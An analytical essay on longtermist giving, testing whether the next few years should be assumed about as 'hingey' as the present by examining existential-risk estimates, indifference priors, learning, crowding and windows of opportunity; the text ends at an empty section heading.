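# Whether the next few years should be assumed to be about as hingey as the present

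## What hingeyness is and where the assumption was made

A donor who wants to improve the long-term future has to choose when to give as well as what to give to. The timing depends partly on hingeyness, which is how much good a fixed sum can do for the long run at a given date. If hingeyness stays the same, a dollar given in three years does as much good as a dollar given this year, leaving investment returns aside. In July 2020 Sjir Hoeijmakers, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, proposed assuming by default that the next few years would be about as hingey as that year. He made this proposal in one sentence of a longer argument for investing money now and donating it later.

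The question comes up mainly among longtermists, who think that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter more than their effects on people alive today. They reason from the size of the future population. Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) calculates that even at only a billion people per century, some 10,000 trillion people are still to come. An existential risk is a risk of losing that future, through human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens are standard examples. To a longtermist, lowering such a risk can look like the best use of money, provided the money does lower it.

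The alternative to spending money now is investing to give, which means investing it and donating it later with the returns. An early example in Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) is Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for 200 years. In 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. Growth at a steady 5% a year would be far larger, turning each dollar into about $17,000 over two centuries, a figure that also appears in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's chapter. So a longtermist who does not mind when the good happens needs a reason to spend today. One reason would be that a dollar can do unusually much good today, and hingeyness is an attempt to make that reason precise.

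### From a preference between dates to a quantity

The word "hingeyness" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history". He had claimed as early as 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. The *Hinge of history* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, defines a hinge of history as a period when people can do far more than usual to shape the distant future. According to the hinge of history hypothesis, we live in such a period now or, in its strong form, at the most influential time there will ever be.

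In September 2019, MacAskill proposed a way to compare how hingey two times are. Suppose you can give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at one of two dates, who must spend it on direct work and may not invest it. The hingier date is the one at which you would rather give the resources. MacAskill meant this to measure how much a single person can do, not how much happens. The twentieth century may have mattered more overall than the seventeenth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so one altruist could conceivably have had more effect then.

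A year later he replaced the preference with a quantity, the expected good one can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He also renamed hingeyness "influentialness" because he worried that the original word sounded unserious. Some writers call the same thing leverage.

The revision changed the substance in two ways. First, MacAskill now stated the hinge hypothesis about people instead of times, because he considered people the more natural class to compare and the more useful one for decisions. A rural farmer in the Central African Republic lacks the opportunities that might make the present important, so the present is not an influential time for the farmer, even if it is for a foundation in London. Second, he dropped the reference to longtermism. The 2019 version had ranked dates by what a longtermist could do with the money, which obscured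 one way the present could turn out not to be very influential. Longtermism might be false, and people might discover the decisive argument against it only decades from now. If so, a donor in those later decades would do more good per dollar than we do, and a definition in terms of expected good of any kind accounts for this.

MacAskill connects the revised notion to a model by the economist Philip Trammell, whose work on the timing of philanthropy also lies behind the Founders Pledge project. In its basic form the expected good done at time $t$ is

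$$h_t \, u(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the amount spent, the curve of $u$ captures how quickly extra money loses its effect, and $h_t$ is a scale factor for the opportunities of the time. Hingeyness is $h_t$. A rich donor does more good than a poor one in the same year, but the year is equally hingey for both if they have the same opportunities.

Under this definition, hingeyness depends on what people *could* do. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have steered him away from politics, would have been highly influential even if they did nothing. Hingeyness also depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has a chance to shape the whole human future but no way of finding out about it. He calls such a moment pivotal but not influential, since nobody there could have turned resources into expected value. The definition also counts only direct spending,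 so it leaves out the advantage that early donors get from compound interest. Otherwise, earlier generations would nearly always count as more influential, because they could invest the money and pass a larger sum to whoever was best placed to use it.

MacAskill calculates "expected" good using the probabilities of the person deciding now, even when the spending lies in the future. Suppose the best use of a unit of money today is worth 1, and you think a future donor is equally likely to find a use worth 2 or one worth only 0.5. The expected value of waiting is then 1.25, so you should pass the money on. If the chance of the better opportunity is only 10%, the expected value of waiting is 0.65, so you should spend now. A year's expected hingeyness is this kind of average, taken over all the ways the year might go and weighted by their probability.

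### The post of July 2020

By the dates in the EA Forum's *Founders Pledge* entry, Hoeijmakers had first written about a long-term investment fund in January 2020. His July post opened a research project to help Founders Pledge decide whether to launch one. (It did. Going by Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* and the current page of Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund started with $1 million and now has about $3.2 million invested.)

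Hoeijmakers models whether a single donor with less than $100 million, who cannot coordinate with anyone else, should spend this year or invest for the next few years. How fast the whole community of like-minded donors should spend and when an investing donor should stop are separate questions, and he leaves the first to Trammell. He warns that even if investing is the right choice now, it may not be once many others do the same or some years have passed. Because the donor can reconsider in two or three years, the decision does not require an estimate of how hingey 2100 will be.

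He never says how many years he means by "few", though. His own calculations compare giving now with giving one year and ten years later, and the Founders Pledge report that came out of the project uses a fixed ten-year horizon. The assumption is easy to accept over two or three years, but more depends on it over ten.

The claim, which can be called the similarity assumption, appears in his discussion of whether good opportunities will be available later. He first considers diminishing returns, where each further dollar does less than the one before, and then changes in the world that happen whatever the donor does. For donors who care about people alive today, the relevant change is how fast poverty and disease are shrinking. For longtermists, it is the change in hingeyness. He gives little weight to the intuition that earlier is better because more of the future is still open to influence,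 since a few years are a small fraction of the time humanity may have left. Conditions specific to the period probably matter more, such as whether humanity has just acquired the power to destroy itself or is growing exceptionally fast. But most arguments that our time is special are about this century or the next few centuries, so he thinks it seems reasonable to assume that "the next few years will be quite similar to this year (in expectation)" in how hingey they are.

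In the notation above, the claim is that

$$E[h_{t+k}] \approx E[h_t]$$

when $k$ is a few years. The "in expectation" matters, because Hoeijmakers does allow for surprises. In a footnote on the danger of losing one's assets, he remarks that a period with warning signs of, say, an approaching war would arguably offer better giving opportunities than average. A donor can think that such a period may come at any time and still have no reason to expect more from 2023 than from 2020.

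He hedges all of this heavily. He writes that the debate about hingeyness is far from finished and that, for now, it would be wise to look for interventions that do well across the range of views. The post gives his own views, not those of Founders Pledge. He had spent hardly any time on most of his estimates and published them mainly to collect corrections. These arrived within days, and he replaced his original spreadsheet with a model that represented his uncertainty better.

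No reader challenged the assumption that the next few years will be about as hingey as the present. Readers disputed the investment returns, the risk of losing the money, the odds that a donor's values would drift and the size of the diminishing returns, and one found the exercise uncomfortably close to free riding on other donors. The closest anyone came to challenging the assumption was a later request for follow-up work on the effect of AI timelines (probability distributions over when AI reaches some stated level). Timelines are relevant because a donor who expects a decisive development on a particular schedule has a reason to treat one year differently from another, but the request came without an argument. Since nobody examined the assumption, the lack of objections supports it less than surviving criticism would have.

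### What the assumption covers

Hoeijmakers and MacAskill define hingeyness differently. Hoeijmakers uses the term for whether good opportunities *exist*. He treats the donor's ability to recognise them as a separate factor, exogenous learning, which is what a donor learns over time, without paying for it, from other people's research, projects others have tried, and moral progress. MacAskill includes knowledge in hingeyness. He thinks it quite possible that future people will have worse opportunities than we do and still be more influential, because they will understand so much more.

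His own illustration of the value of information shows how much the two definitions can differ. Suppose that a donor today has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for a unit of money, that the right use is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing, and that a donor in three years will have an 80% chance of choosing correctly from the same options. Hingeyness then rises by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, under MacAskill's definition, but stays the same under Hoeijmakers's, which attributes the whole gain to learning. Either definition works as long as the gain is counted once. It is left out if someone combines Hoeijmakers's assumption that hingeyness will stay about the same with MacAskill's definition, and concludes that waiting a few years gains a donor nothing apart from interest. Hoeijmakers believed nearly the opposite, because he expected learning to be fast in a field as young as the study of how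 to help the long-term future. Most of the experts whom Founders Pledge surveyed for the later report agreed that learning was the strongest force making future giving more cost-effective.

The assumption also leaves out crowding. If other donors with the same aims fill the best opportunities first, a dollar in three years does less good even if the world offers just as much to do. One commenter thought the money available from like-minded donors could easily grow by half in five years. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the total produces the same gain, the marginal dollar would then be worth a third less. Hoeijmakers had assumed a much smaller effect, pointing to global health charities that had absorbed a great deal of money with little loss of effectiveness. He raised his estimate somewhat after the exchange. Another commenter replied that global health is an extreme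 case, because effective altruists supply a very small share of the money there but a large share in work on AI risk. That reply seems right to me for a longtermist donor, so assuming flat returns seems too optimistic. We therefore can't answer the opening question from the similarity assumption alone. Even if the opportunities stay the same, a dollar in three years may do more good because donors have learned more, or less good because there are more of them.

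The assumption also allows hingeyness to rise or fall enormously over centuries. If it fell by 1% a year, for example, it would fall by about 3% in three years, which any donor could ignore next to the other uncertainties, but by about 63% in a century.

The similarity assumption is just as compatible with the present being special, because it compares this year only with the few that follow, and all of them may be extraordinary. Hoeijmakers argues from the reasons for thinking our time is special, by considering how long a period they apply to. MacAskill, who doubts the hinge of history hypothesis, makes a similar point about a longer period. He says that living early in history, on a single planet and amid rapid growth would plausibly make any time in the next few centuries as influential as today. Believers in the hypothesis and sceptics can therefore both accept the similarity assumption.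 They have to reject it only if they expect a large change within those few years, for instance because the best chances to reduce some risk are about to close or have not yet opened.

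## The argument from century-long risk to similar years

Hoeijmakers moved from a special century to similar years in one sentence, and the premise he gave there is not enough to reach his conclusion. With the unstated steps added, the argument is:

1. Most arguments that our time is special concern a century or more.
2. Those arguments do not single out any year within that period.
3. Without a reason to single out a year, we should spread expected hingeyness evenly over the years.
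4. Nothing else that determines hingeyness changes much within a few years.

Together these steps would support the similarity assumption. The word "most" causes a problem, though, because a donor has to weigh arguments by their strength rather than count them. Suppose five arguments concern the whole century and a sixth concerns the next five years. If the sixth is right, those five years are a hundred times as hingey as the years after them, and if it is wrong, all the years are equally hingey. A donor who gives it a 10% chance should expect the next five years to be about eleven times as hingey as the later ones (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9). Adding more arguments about the century would not change that. So Hoeijmakers's argument works only if the exceptions are weak as well as few. His post did not discuss the most likely exceptions, which are arguments about AI that name particular years.

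### Whether the reasons last a century

The fullest list of arguments from that time is in MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which also gives his first definition of hingeyness. He names two views on which something like the hinge of history hypothesis would be true. On the time of perils view, humanity already has the technology to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so, and the risk will later fall to a very low level. On the value lock-in view, people will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI) this century, it will quickly become superintelligent, and either the system or whoever controls it will determine how the entire future goes.

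MacAskill adds that we live early in history, on a single planet and amid rapid growth. Sharing one planet makes cooperation easier and extinction more likely. If the long-run trend continues, growth may soon reach the fastest rate it will ever reach.

Most of this fits Hoeijmakers's description. There was no prospect of humanity settling another planet between 2020 and 2023. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Existential risk and the future of humanity* (2019), dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic bomb. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity could not survive many centuries at that level of risk. Parfit, as MacAskill quotes him, also had the next few centuries in mind.

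But MacAskill's readers argued about centuries partly because he asked how likely it is that this *century* is the most influential. The causes they had in mind may not take a century. Living on one planet is a lasting condition that any two neighbouring years share, but a lock-in could be a short event on an unknown date. If the transition to superintelligence took two years, those two years might decide nearly everything, and the rest of the century would be preparation or aftermath. "This century" is how long the condition lasts in the argument about one planet, but in the argument about lock-in we say it only because we don't know the date.

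The possible past hinges on MacAskill's list also differ greatly in length. One is the hunter-gatherer era, when one person could have affected technological progress far more than anyone can today. Another is the founding of the United States, especially the time around the Philadelphia Convention, which drafted the Constitution over the summer of 1787. Someone in 1784 could have reasoned that most arguments for the importance of their age concerned the whole century, and so expected 1787 to be much like 1784. That expectation might have been reasonable given what they knew, but it could still have been badly wrong.

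How long the special period lasts also affects when a donor should give. *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* (Convergence Analysis, 2020) points out that if influence is high now and will stay high for centuries, the choice of when to give depends mostly on other things, such as whether the effects of a gift compound. If the period is short, the case for acting at once is stronger. Lasting conditions give Hoeijmakers a positive reason to expect similar years, while for short events on unknown dates he merely has no reason to expect different ones.

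### What one in six per century implies for a single year

The arguments can imply that risk rises or falls over the century without naming a year. Ord's estimates are an example. He uses the fossil record to estimate that natural existential risk is at most about 1 in 10,000 per century. He puts the risk from existing human-made dangers at about 30 times that, and the risk from emerging technologies about 50 times higher again. His total for the coming century is roughly one in six, almost all of it from technologies such as engineered pathogens and advanced AI. He also expects the risk to increase with each century of continued technological progress, unless humanity makes a serious effort to protect itself.

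Hoeijmakers uses the one-in-six figure in a different part of his post, where he wants a lower limit on the yearly chance that an investor loses the money. If the annual risk $r$ is constant, then

$$(1-r)^{100} = \tfrac{5}{6}, \qquad r \approx 0.18\%,$$

which he rounds to 0.2%. He then remarks that Ord seems to think the risk is increasing, since most of it comes from future technologies, and suggests that the figure for the present should perhaps be 0.1%. He doesn't apply this correction to hingeyness, although it bears on it directly. If today's risk is below the century's average and the total stays the same, some later years must be above the average.

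We can calculate how much difference this makes over a few years. Suppose that annual risk starts at 0.1% and the century still totals one in six. If risk rises in a straight line, it has to reach about 0.26% by the end of the century, and it grows by about 8% in the first five years. If it grows exponentially, the rate is about 1.1% a year, which adds about 6% in five years. Either change is small for a donor who could earn 5% on an investment in a single year. But the same total is also compatible with a risk that stays at 0.1% except during one very dangerous decade:

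| Path of annual risk | This year | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Straight-line rise | 0.10% | 0.108% | 0.116% | 0.26% |
| Exponential rise | 0.10% | 0.106% | 0.112% | 0.30% |
| Dangerous decade starting in 3 years | 0.10% | 0.92% | 0.92% | 0.10% |

Someone who knows only the century's total can't choose between these rows. In the last row, annual risk rises ninefold within the period that Hoeijmakers calls the next few years. To exclude that row, he needs evidence about when particular dangers will arrive, which an estimate for the whole century does not provide.

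The gentle slopes also depend on the 0.1% starting point, which Hoeijmakers proposed very tentatively. Ord's breakdown allows a much lower one. Natural risk and existing human-made risk add up to about 0.31% per century, or 0.003% per year. If emerging technologies posed no risk yet, that would be all of today's risk, and it would have to grow much faster to reach the same total. Over five years, the risk would rise by a third if it grew exponentially, at about 5.8% a year, and would become almost seven times as high if it grew linearly.

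This case is extreme, because some of the emerging risk, such as the risk from engineered pathogens, surely exists already. The truth is probably somewhere between the two starting points, and the difference between them is large for a donor with a ten-year horizon.

Hingeyness depends on how much a donor can do about a risk, and the best time to work on a risk may be long before the year when it is greatest. These percentages therefore don't measure changes in hingeyness itself. The calculation still removes one possible argument for assuming that the next few years will be about as hingey as the present, because a century's total risk doesn't imply equal risk each year without a further assumption.

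### Spreading hingeyness evenly over the years

Hoeijmakers could answer that we should assume the flat line when we know nothing more. This applies the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them.

The rule treats having no reason to think that the years differ the same as having a reason to think that they don't. You might give a one-in-six chance of landing on a four both to a die you have measured and weighed and to one you have never seen before. If each then landed on four five times in a row, you should begin to suspect the unfamiliar die but hardly change your mind about the measured one. Similarly, a donor who expects equal hingeyness only out of ignorance should be ready to give up that expectation on fairly modest evidence, such as a credible forecast that a dangerous technology will arrive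 in 2027. A donor who expects it because the relevant conditions last for decades can require stronger evidence.

The more technical difficulty is that "evenly" has no meaning until we choose a scale. The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated this by asking how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is one third if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, one half if we choose its distance from the centre, and one quarter if we choose its midpoint. Each method treats the possibilities evenly, and ignorance alone gives us no reason to prefer one.

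Ord and MacAskill ran into the same difficulty in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post. MacAskill had given every century of civilisation an equal chance of being the most influential. If there are a million centuries to come and we consider only the first tenth of them, ours has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Ord objected that the probability should fall over time, because some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once.

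Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that an event that has not happened in $n$ periods has a probability of $1/(n+2)$ in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000. This amounts to giving equal weight to centuries 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. If we count people instead of centuries, the figure rises again, to about 1 in 20, because about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now.

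MacAskill replied that he was applying indifference to "I am at the most influential time ever" while Ord was applying it to "there is a lock-in event this century", and that applying indifference to different propositions is a well-known way to get inconsistent probabilities. He also complained that Ord's answer depends heavily on whether we start counting at the origin of our species, the start of civilisation or the industrial revolution. Ord accepted that the starting point was a problem and said his main claim was the weaker one, that the probability should decline.

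MacAskill's and Ord's estimates for this century differ by a factor of 5,000, but this hardly affects Hoeijmakers's argument, which depends only on the ratio between neighbouring years. On MacAskill's prior that ratio is 1. On Ord's it is almost exactly 1, because one more year adds little to the 200,000 that humans have already existed. If we count people instead of years, neighbouring years differ by about 1%, the rate at which the world's population changes. So a donor can be completely unsure whether this century is special and still think that next year will be about as hingey as this one.

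Other scales do produce large differences between nearby years. Suppose that a decisive event will happen between one and a hundred years from now, and that we spread its probability evenly over the logarithm of the time from now, so that each doubling of the wait gets the same probability. The first year of that period then gets 15% of the probability and the sixth only 3%, whereas an even spread over calendar years gives each about 1%. This logarithmic scale is hard to defend for comparing years, because its peak depends on when someone uses it. A donor who starts afresh in 2023 would find 2023 as special as a donor in 2020 found 2020. Ord avoids this by counting from a fixed date in the past.

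Carl Shulman wrote in a comment on MacAskill's post that we should distribute the chance of lock-in "more by technological levels than calendar years". This makes sense for risks from emerging technologies, because they come from new capabilities rather than the passage of time. If technology advances by the same amount every year, both methods assign the same chance to each year. If each unit of research effort carries the same chance of a decisive event, 3% annual growth in effort raises the yearly chance by 16% over five years, while 20% annual growth raises it to about two and a half times its starting level.

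In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used little more than the length of time people had been trying to build AGI to estimate when it would arrive. The research institute Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report that the basic model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson started the count in 1956, gave the first trial a 1 in 300 chance of success and arrived at a 4% probability of AGI by 2036.

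With those settings, the chance of AGI in a single year barely changes, from about 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure to 1 in 369 five years later. But when Davidson counted researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose by a factor of two to four, because much more of the total effort falls in recent and coming years. His forecast is now out of date, but anyone making this kind of forecast still has to choose which unit to count.

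There is one good argument for using calendar time after all. A later commenter on MacAskill's post adapted it from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who looked for probabilities that stay the same when we restate a problem in an equivalent way. Suppose you wake up knowing nothing about the world and have to say how likely it is that the decisive moment, if still to come, will arrive within ten days. You should give the same answer whether you wake up tomorrow or in a hundred years, because you could not tell the two situations apart. The only continuous distribution with this property is the exponential one. It gives the flat line Hoeijmakers wants, because the chance per day or per year, given that the event has not yet happened, is constant.

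But as the commenter acknowledged, the argument holds only for someone who knows nothing about how the risk will change, and we have some evidence about that. If Ord is right that nearly all of the risk comes from technologies still in development, we have a reason to expect the risk to rise.

A more modest defence seems to work better. Over a short enough period, any quantity that changes smoothly is nearly constant, whichever scale we use. If expected hingeyness grows at a rate $g$, then

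$$\frac{E[h_{t+k}]}{E[h_t]} \approx e^{gk}.$$

If we call two years similar when their hingeyness differs by less than 10%, hingeyness can grow by up to 3.2% a year over three years, but only by about 0.95% a year over ten. The 1.1% growth calculated from Ord's figure is well below the first limit and slightly above the second. So we don't need indifference if we have grounds to believe that hingeyness changes slowly. Those grounds have to come from knowledge of technology and politics, not from the lack of an argument that names a year.

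### What else can change in a few years

Hoeijmakers considered that hingeyness might fall steadily because earlier donors have more of the future left to influence. MacAskill quotes a similar observation from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, that the closer a generation lives to the extinction of the species, the less power it has over what comes after, because it has so few successors.

Suppose $T$ years remain and a gift improves each of them by the same amount. A gift made a year later improves only $T-1$ years, so the delay loses $1/T$ of the benefit. Ord expects Earth to stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Even if only 100 million remain, delaying a $1 million gift by a year loses the equivalent of one cent. If later years contain more people than the next one, for example because humanity settles other planets, the loss is smaller still.

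The effect would be noticeable only if the future were short. For $1/T$ to equal an annual risk of 0.18%, $T$ would have to be about 550 years, and someone who expected so short a future would have much less reason to be a longtermist. The formula also assumes a fixed end date. If civilisation instead has the same 0.18% chance of ending every year, the expected future is about 550 years now and will still be about 550 years next year if civilisation survives until then. The only downside of waiting a year is then the 0.18% chance that it doesn't survive. Hoeijmakers was therefore right to dismiss this effect.

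A related argument is harder to dismiss because the relevant $T$ is often much shorter than the future of humanity. Convergence Analysis cites Ord's point that it is better to correct a wrong course early. Effective altruists might be training specialists for one risk when more general skills would be more useful. If a research field will grow for twenty years before its direction becomes hard to change, and each year of better direction is worth the same, a year's delay loses 5% of the benefit. Convergence Analysis also gives the example of AI regulation. European officials were already working on the first rules, which would be hard to change once written and would limit what later rules could do. If such a process lasts five years, a donor loses a fifth of the benefit by waiting one year and all of it by waiting five.

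In his replies to commenters, MacAskill says that hingeyness rises with the availability of pivotal moments and with knowledge of how to improve the long-run future. It falls with a larger population, more spending on long-term influence, and a higher chance that an earlier event has already settled how that future goes. Population grows too slowly to make much difference in a few years. The chance of an earlier settling event also grows too slowly if it is similar to Ord's annual risk, since 0.18% a year adds up to only 0.9% in five years.

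Knowledge and spending can change much faster. Many of the experts surveyed for Founders Pledge's *Investing to give* thought there was a meaningful probability that ten years of learning would make the best giving opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective. A steady tenfold improvement over ten years is about 26% a year, which doubles the value of a gift in three years. Shulman emphasises a change in the opposite direction. He expects each additional longtermist to have much less influence as the movement grows, because founding a field such as AI safety does far more good per person than enlarging an existing one by 1%.

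If hingeyness includes learning and crowding, as it does for MacAskill, the fourth step of the argument is false unless the two happen to cancel out. Hoeijmakers can keep the step because he counts them separately, but it then supports a much weaker conclusion.

That leaves the availability of pivotal moments, which his assumption is mainly about. Convergence Analysis describes these as windows of opportunity that open and close. A group trying to influence the use of quantum computing could achieve something in 2020 but nothing in the sixteenth century. The rules for space may become easier to influence once people are closer to settling there. A window can also close within months, for example when a government passes a law.

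Hoeijmakers could reply that other opportunities will arise in the meantime, and that a donor who is free to choose among causes will usually find one about as good. This reply depends on how much better the best opportunity is than the rest. If a donor's opportunities are all worth between 0.9 and 1 per dollar, losing the best one costs at most a tenth of the value. If the best is worth 10 and the next best is worth 1, the donor loses nine tenths. The fourth step is therefore plausible for someone who sees many comparable ways to help the long-term future, but much less plausible for someone who thinks that one way matters far more than the others and can only be pursued before a deadline.

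## How a year's risk differs from what can be achieved in it

A large asteroid was about as likely to hit Earth in 1600 as in 1970. MacAskill puts the chance at about one in a hundred million per year if people do nothing about it, and *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a post on the EA Forum, also treats this risk as roughly constant over time. But nobody in 1600 knew about the danger or could have reduced it. Astronomers have since found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95% of those larger than one kilometre. Although the rate at which asteroids arrive did not change, funding a search would have been useless in 1600, became useful once the instruments were good enough, and became much less useful as the search succeeded.

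For MacAskill, a time is a hinge if people can do an unusual amount to reduce the risk of extinction. A high risk that nobody could reduce would make no difference to what we should do. Hoeijmakers gave the arguments from existential risk as his example of reasons to think our time is special, and then drew a conclusion about hingeyness. To draw that conclusion from those arguments, we also need to know what money can do to reduce the risk in each year.

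### What a unit of money achieves

The expected good that a unit of money does when a donor spends it in year $t$ is

$$h_t = \Delta_t V_t + B_t.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how much the money lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, $V_t$ is the value of the future that the catastrophe would destroy, and $B_t$ is any improvement to a future that humanity would have had anyway. If $1 million lowers the probability by one in a billion, and 10,000 trillion people would live in that future, the first term is 10 million lives.

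Money spent in one year can lower the risk in many later years. If $\delta_{t,s}$ is the amount by which a unit spent in year $t$ lowers the risk in year $s$, then for small risks

$$\Delta_t \approx \sum_{s \ge t} \delta_{t,s}.$$

This year's risk limits only the first term of the sum, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. The other terms depend on the risk in later years and on how much today's money can reduce it.

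$B_t$ doesn't depend on extinction risk. In 1600, humanity had no technology that could destroy it, yet $B_t$ may have been large. MacAskill thinks that people then had few ways to affect the long-run future, except possibly by shaping values that might last for a very long time, for instance through religious institutions.

$V_t$ does depend on risk, and in the opposite direction from $\Delta_t$. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, describes a simple model in which reducing existential risk has a large value but not an overwhelming one. We get a result of this kind if we assume that the annual risk $r$ never changes. When each year of civilisation is worth $v$, the expected value of the future is $v/r$. Removing a tenth of this year's risk then gains

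$$0.1\,r \times \frac{v}{r} = 0.1\,v,$$

which is a tenth of one year's value, whatever $r$ is. So a unit of money that removes a tenth of the year's risk does as much good in a world with a 1% annual risk as in one with 0.1%. The more dangerous world has ten times as much risk to remove, but only a tenth as much future to save.

The two effects cancel only if the danger lasts. If the risk is 1% this year and 0.1% in every later year, removing a tenth of this year's risk is worth ten times as much as it would be if the risk stayed at 1%. MacAskill likewise argues that if the risk stays high indefinitely, we should not expect a very long future, and the case for reducing the risk loses most of its force. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to reductions that last for different lengths of time. Persistence matters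 because a policy that lowers the risk for one year and a policy that lowers it permanently can have the same effect this year but very different values.

Unless a dangerous period is about to end, $V_t$ changes little from one year to the next. MacAskill leaves the chance that humanity won't survive until the later year out of hingeyness, because Trammell's model includes it in its discount rate for later benefits. Hoeijmakers counts it as a chance of losing the invested money. A donor who subtracts that chance and also lowers the hingeyness of later years because humanity may be gone by then counts the same risk twice.

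### Early work and late work

Most of the change over a few years therefore comes from $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord argues that the value of an hour's work can differ by a factor of ten depending on when someone does it. He gives one general reason to work later, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less we know about its form, its likelihood and what would help. A researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another risk was more serious, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

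He expected most AI risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. If the value of specific research rises tenfold at a steady rate over those 25 to 35 years, it grows by 7 to 10% a year, or by 22 to 32% in three years. A donor who expects the danger much sooner can foresee it more clearly and has less to gain by waiting.

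Ord's reasons for working early apply to other kinds of work. Improving the skills of a field's members, like correcting a wrong course, is worth more when more time is left to benefit. An extra hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred extra hours of work later, though very fast growth may change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He is least sure about what he calls serial depth, where each stage of the work has to wait for the one before, as with the floors of a skyscraper. The business examples he knew of had delays of a couple of years at most.

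He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, improving themselves and growing the field, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that gives the subject academic standing or shows whether a risk is credible.

Hingeyness may change less than the value of any one kind of work, because a donor can choose the best kind each year. Suppose the value of building a field, per unit of money, falls steadily from 10 now to 2 in twenty years, while the value of research rises from 1 to 10. A donor who switches from field-building to research at the right time gets 10 at the start, about 6 in the middle and 10 at the end.

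### Other donors and closing windows

How much an extra unit of work adds also depends on how much other people do. A reader of the EA Forum's repost of Ord's essay argued that if AI risk might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the first 20, then someone who works now does a larger share of the total if AI comes early. Another reader replied that this effect cancels out, because whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only harder ones for everybody else.

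Both readers are partly right. Suppose the two dates are equally likely, other people will have done 10 units of work by year 10 and 100 units by year 50, and returns are logarithmic. An extra unit is then worth about 1/10 if the risk comes in year 10 and about 1/100 if it comes in year 50, whenever it is done before the risk arrives. So the second reader's cancellation holds within each case. But a unit of work done today helps in both cases and is worth 0.055 on average, while a unit done in year 30 helps only in the second and is worth 0.005. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues from the same assumptions (uncertain dates, diminishing returns and more workers in future) that, other things equal, we should prefer earlier work and risks that might come early. Early work has an elevenfold advantage in this example, which Ord's tenfold penalty for nearsighted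 research would nearly cancel.

Crowding can change quickly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* roughly estimates that the funding available to effective altruism grew 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, though spending may have grown more slowly. If spending did grow at that rate and returns were logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar would have fallen by 27% in one year and 61% in three.

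Funding can also shrink. Convergence Analysis mentions that effective altruism or longtermism could collapse or fade away, which would leave more for the remaining donors to do. Something like this happened on a smaller scale in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its foundation, one of the movement's large funders, collapsed. A donor could not have predicted either the growth in funding or the collapse from the annual risk of extinction.

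What a donor can achieve can change even faster when a window of opportunity opens or closes. While officials are drafting a law or founders are writing the charter of a new institution, a donor can pay for expert advice on the text. EU officials were preparing rules on AI in 2020, and these became the AI Act in 2024. Most of the chance to influence that law fell within those four years, although the danger from AI did not peak then.

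An early intervention can also do lasting harm, as Convergence Analysis warns, by locking in a bad choice or driving out better efforts. This risk makes learning more valuable. In the earlier example, where a wrong choice did no harm, raising the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 80% made a gift a third more valuable. If a wrong choice does as much harm as the right one does good, the same improvement triples the gift's expected value, from 0.2 to 0.6.

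A window is also useless to people who don't recognise it. Greg Lewis, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, doubts that our descendants will be able to tell reliably whether they are living at a hinge. He suggests spending heavily even when the evidence is only partial. If the chance that this decade is decisive normally looks like one in a million and now looks like 1%, perhaps we should drop everything else, provided we don't expect it to look that high again for a thousand years. MacAskill answered that he could hardly imagine giving this decade a 1% chance while being confident that the chance was much lower in each of the next 99 decades. This is close to the similarity assumption, with decades in place of years. Evidence that our time is decisive will usually make the period just after look more important too.

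### A risk in year 10 with a deadline in year 4

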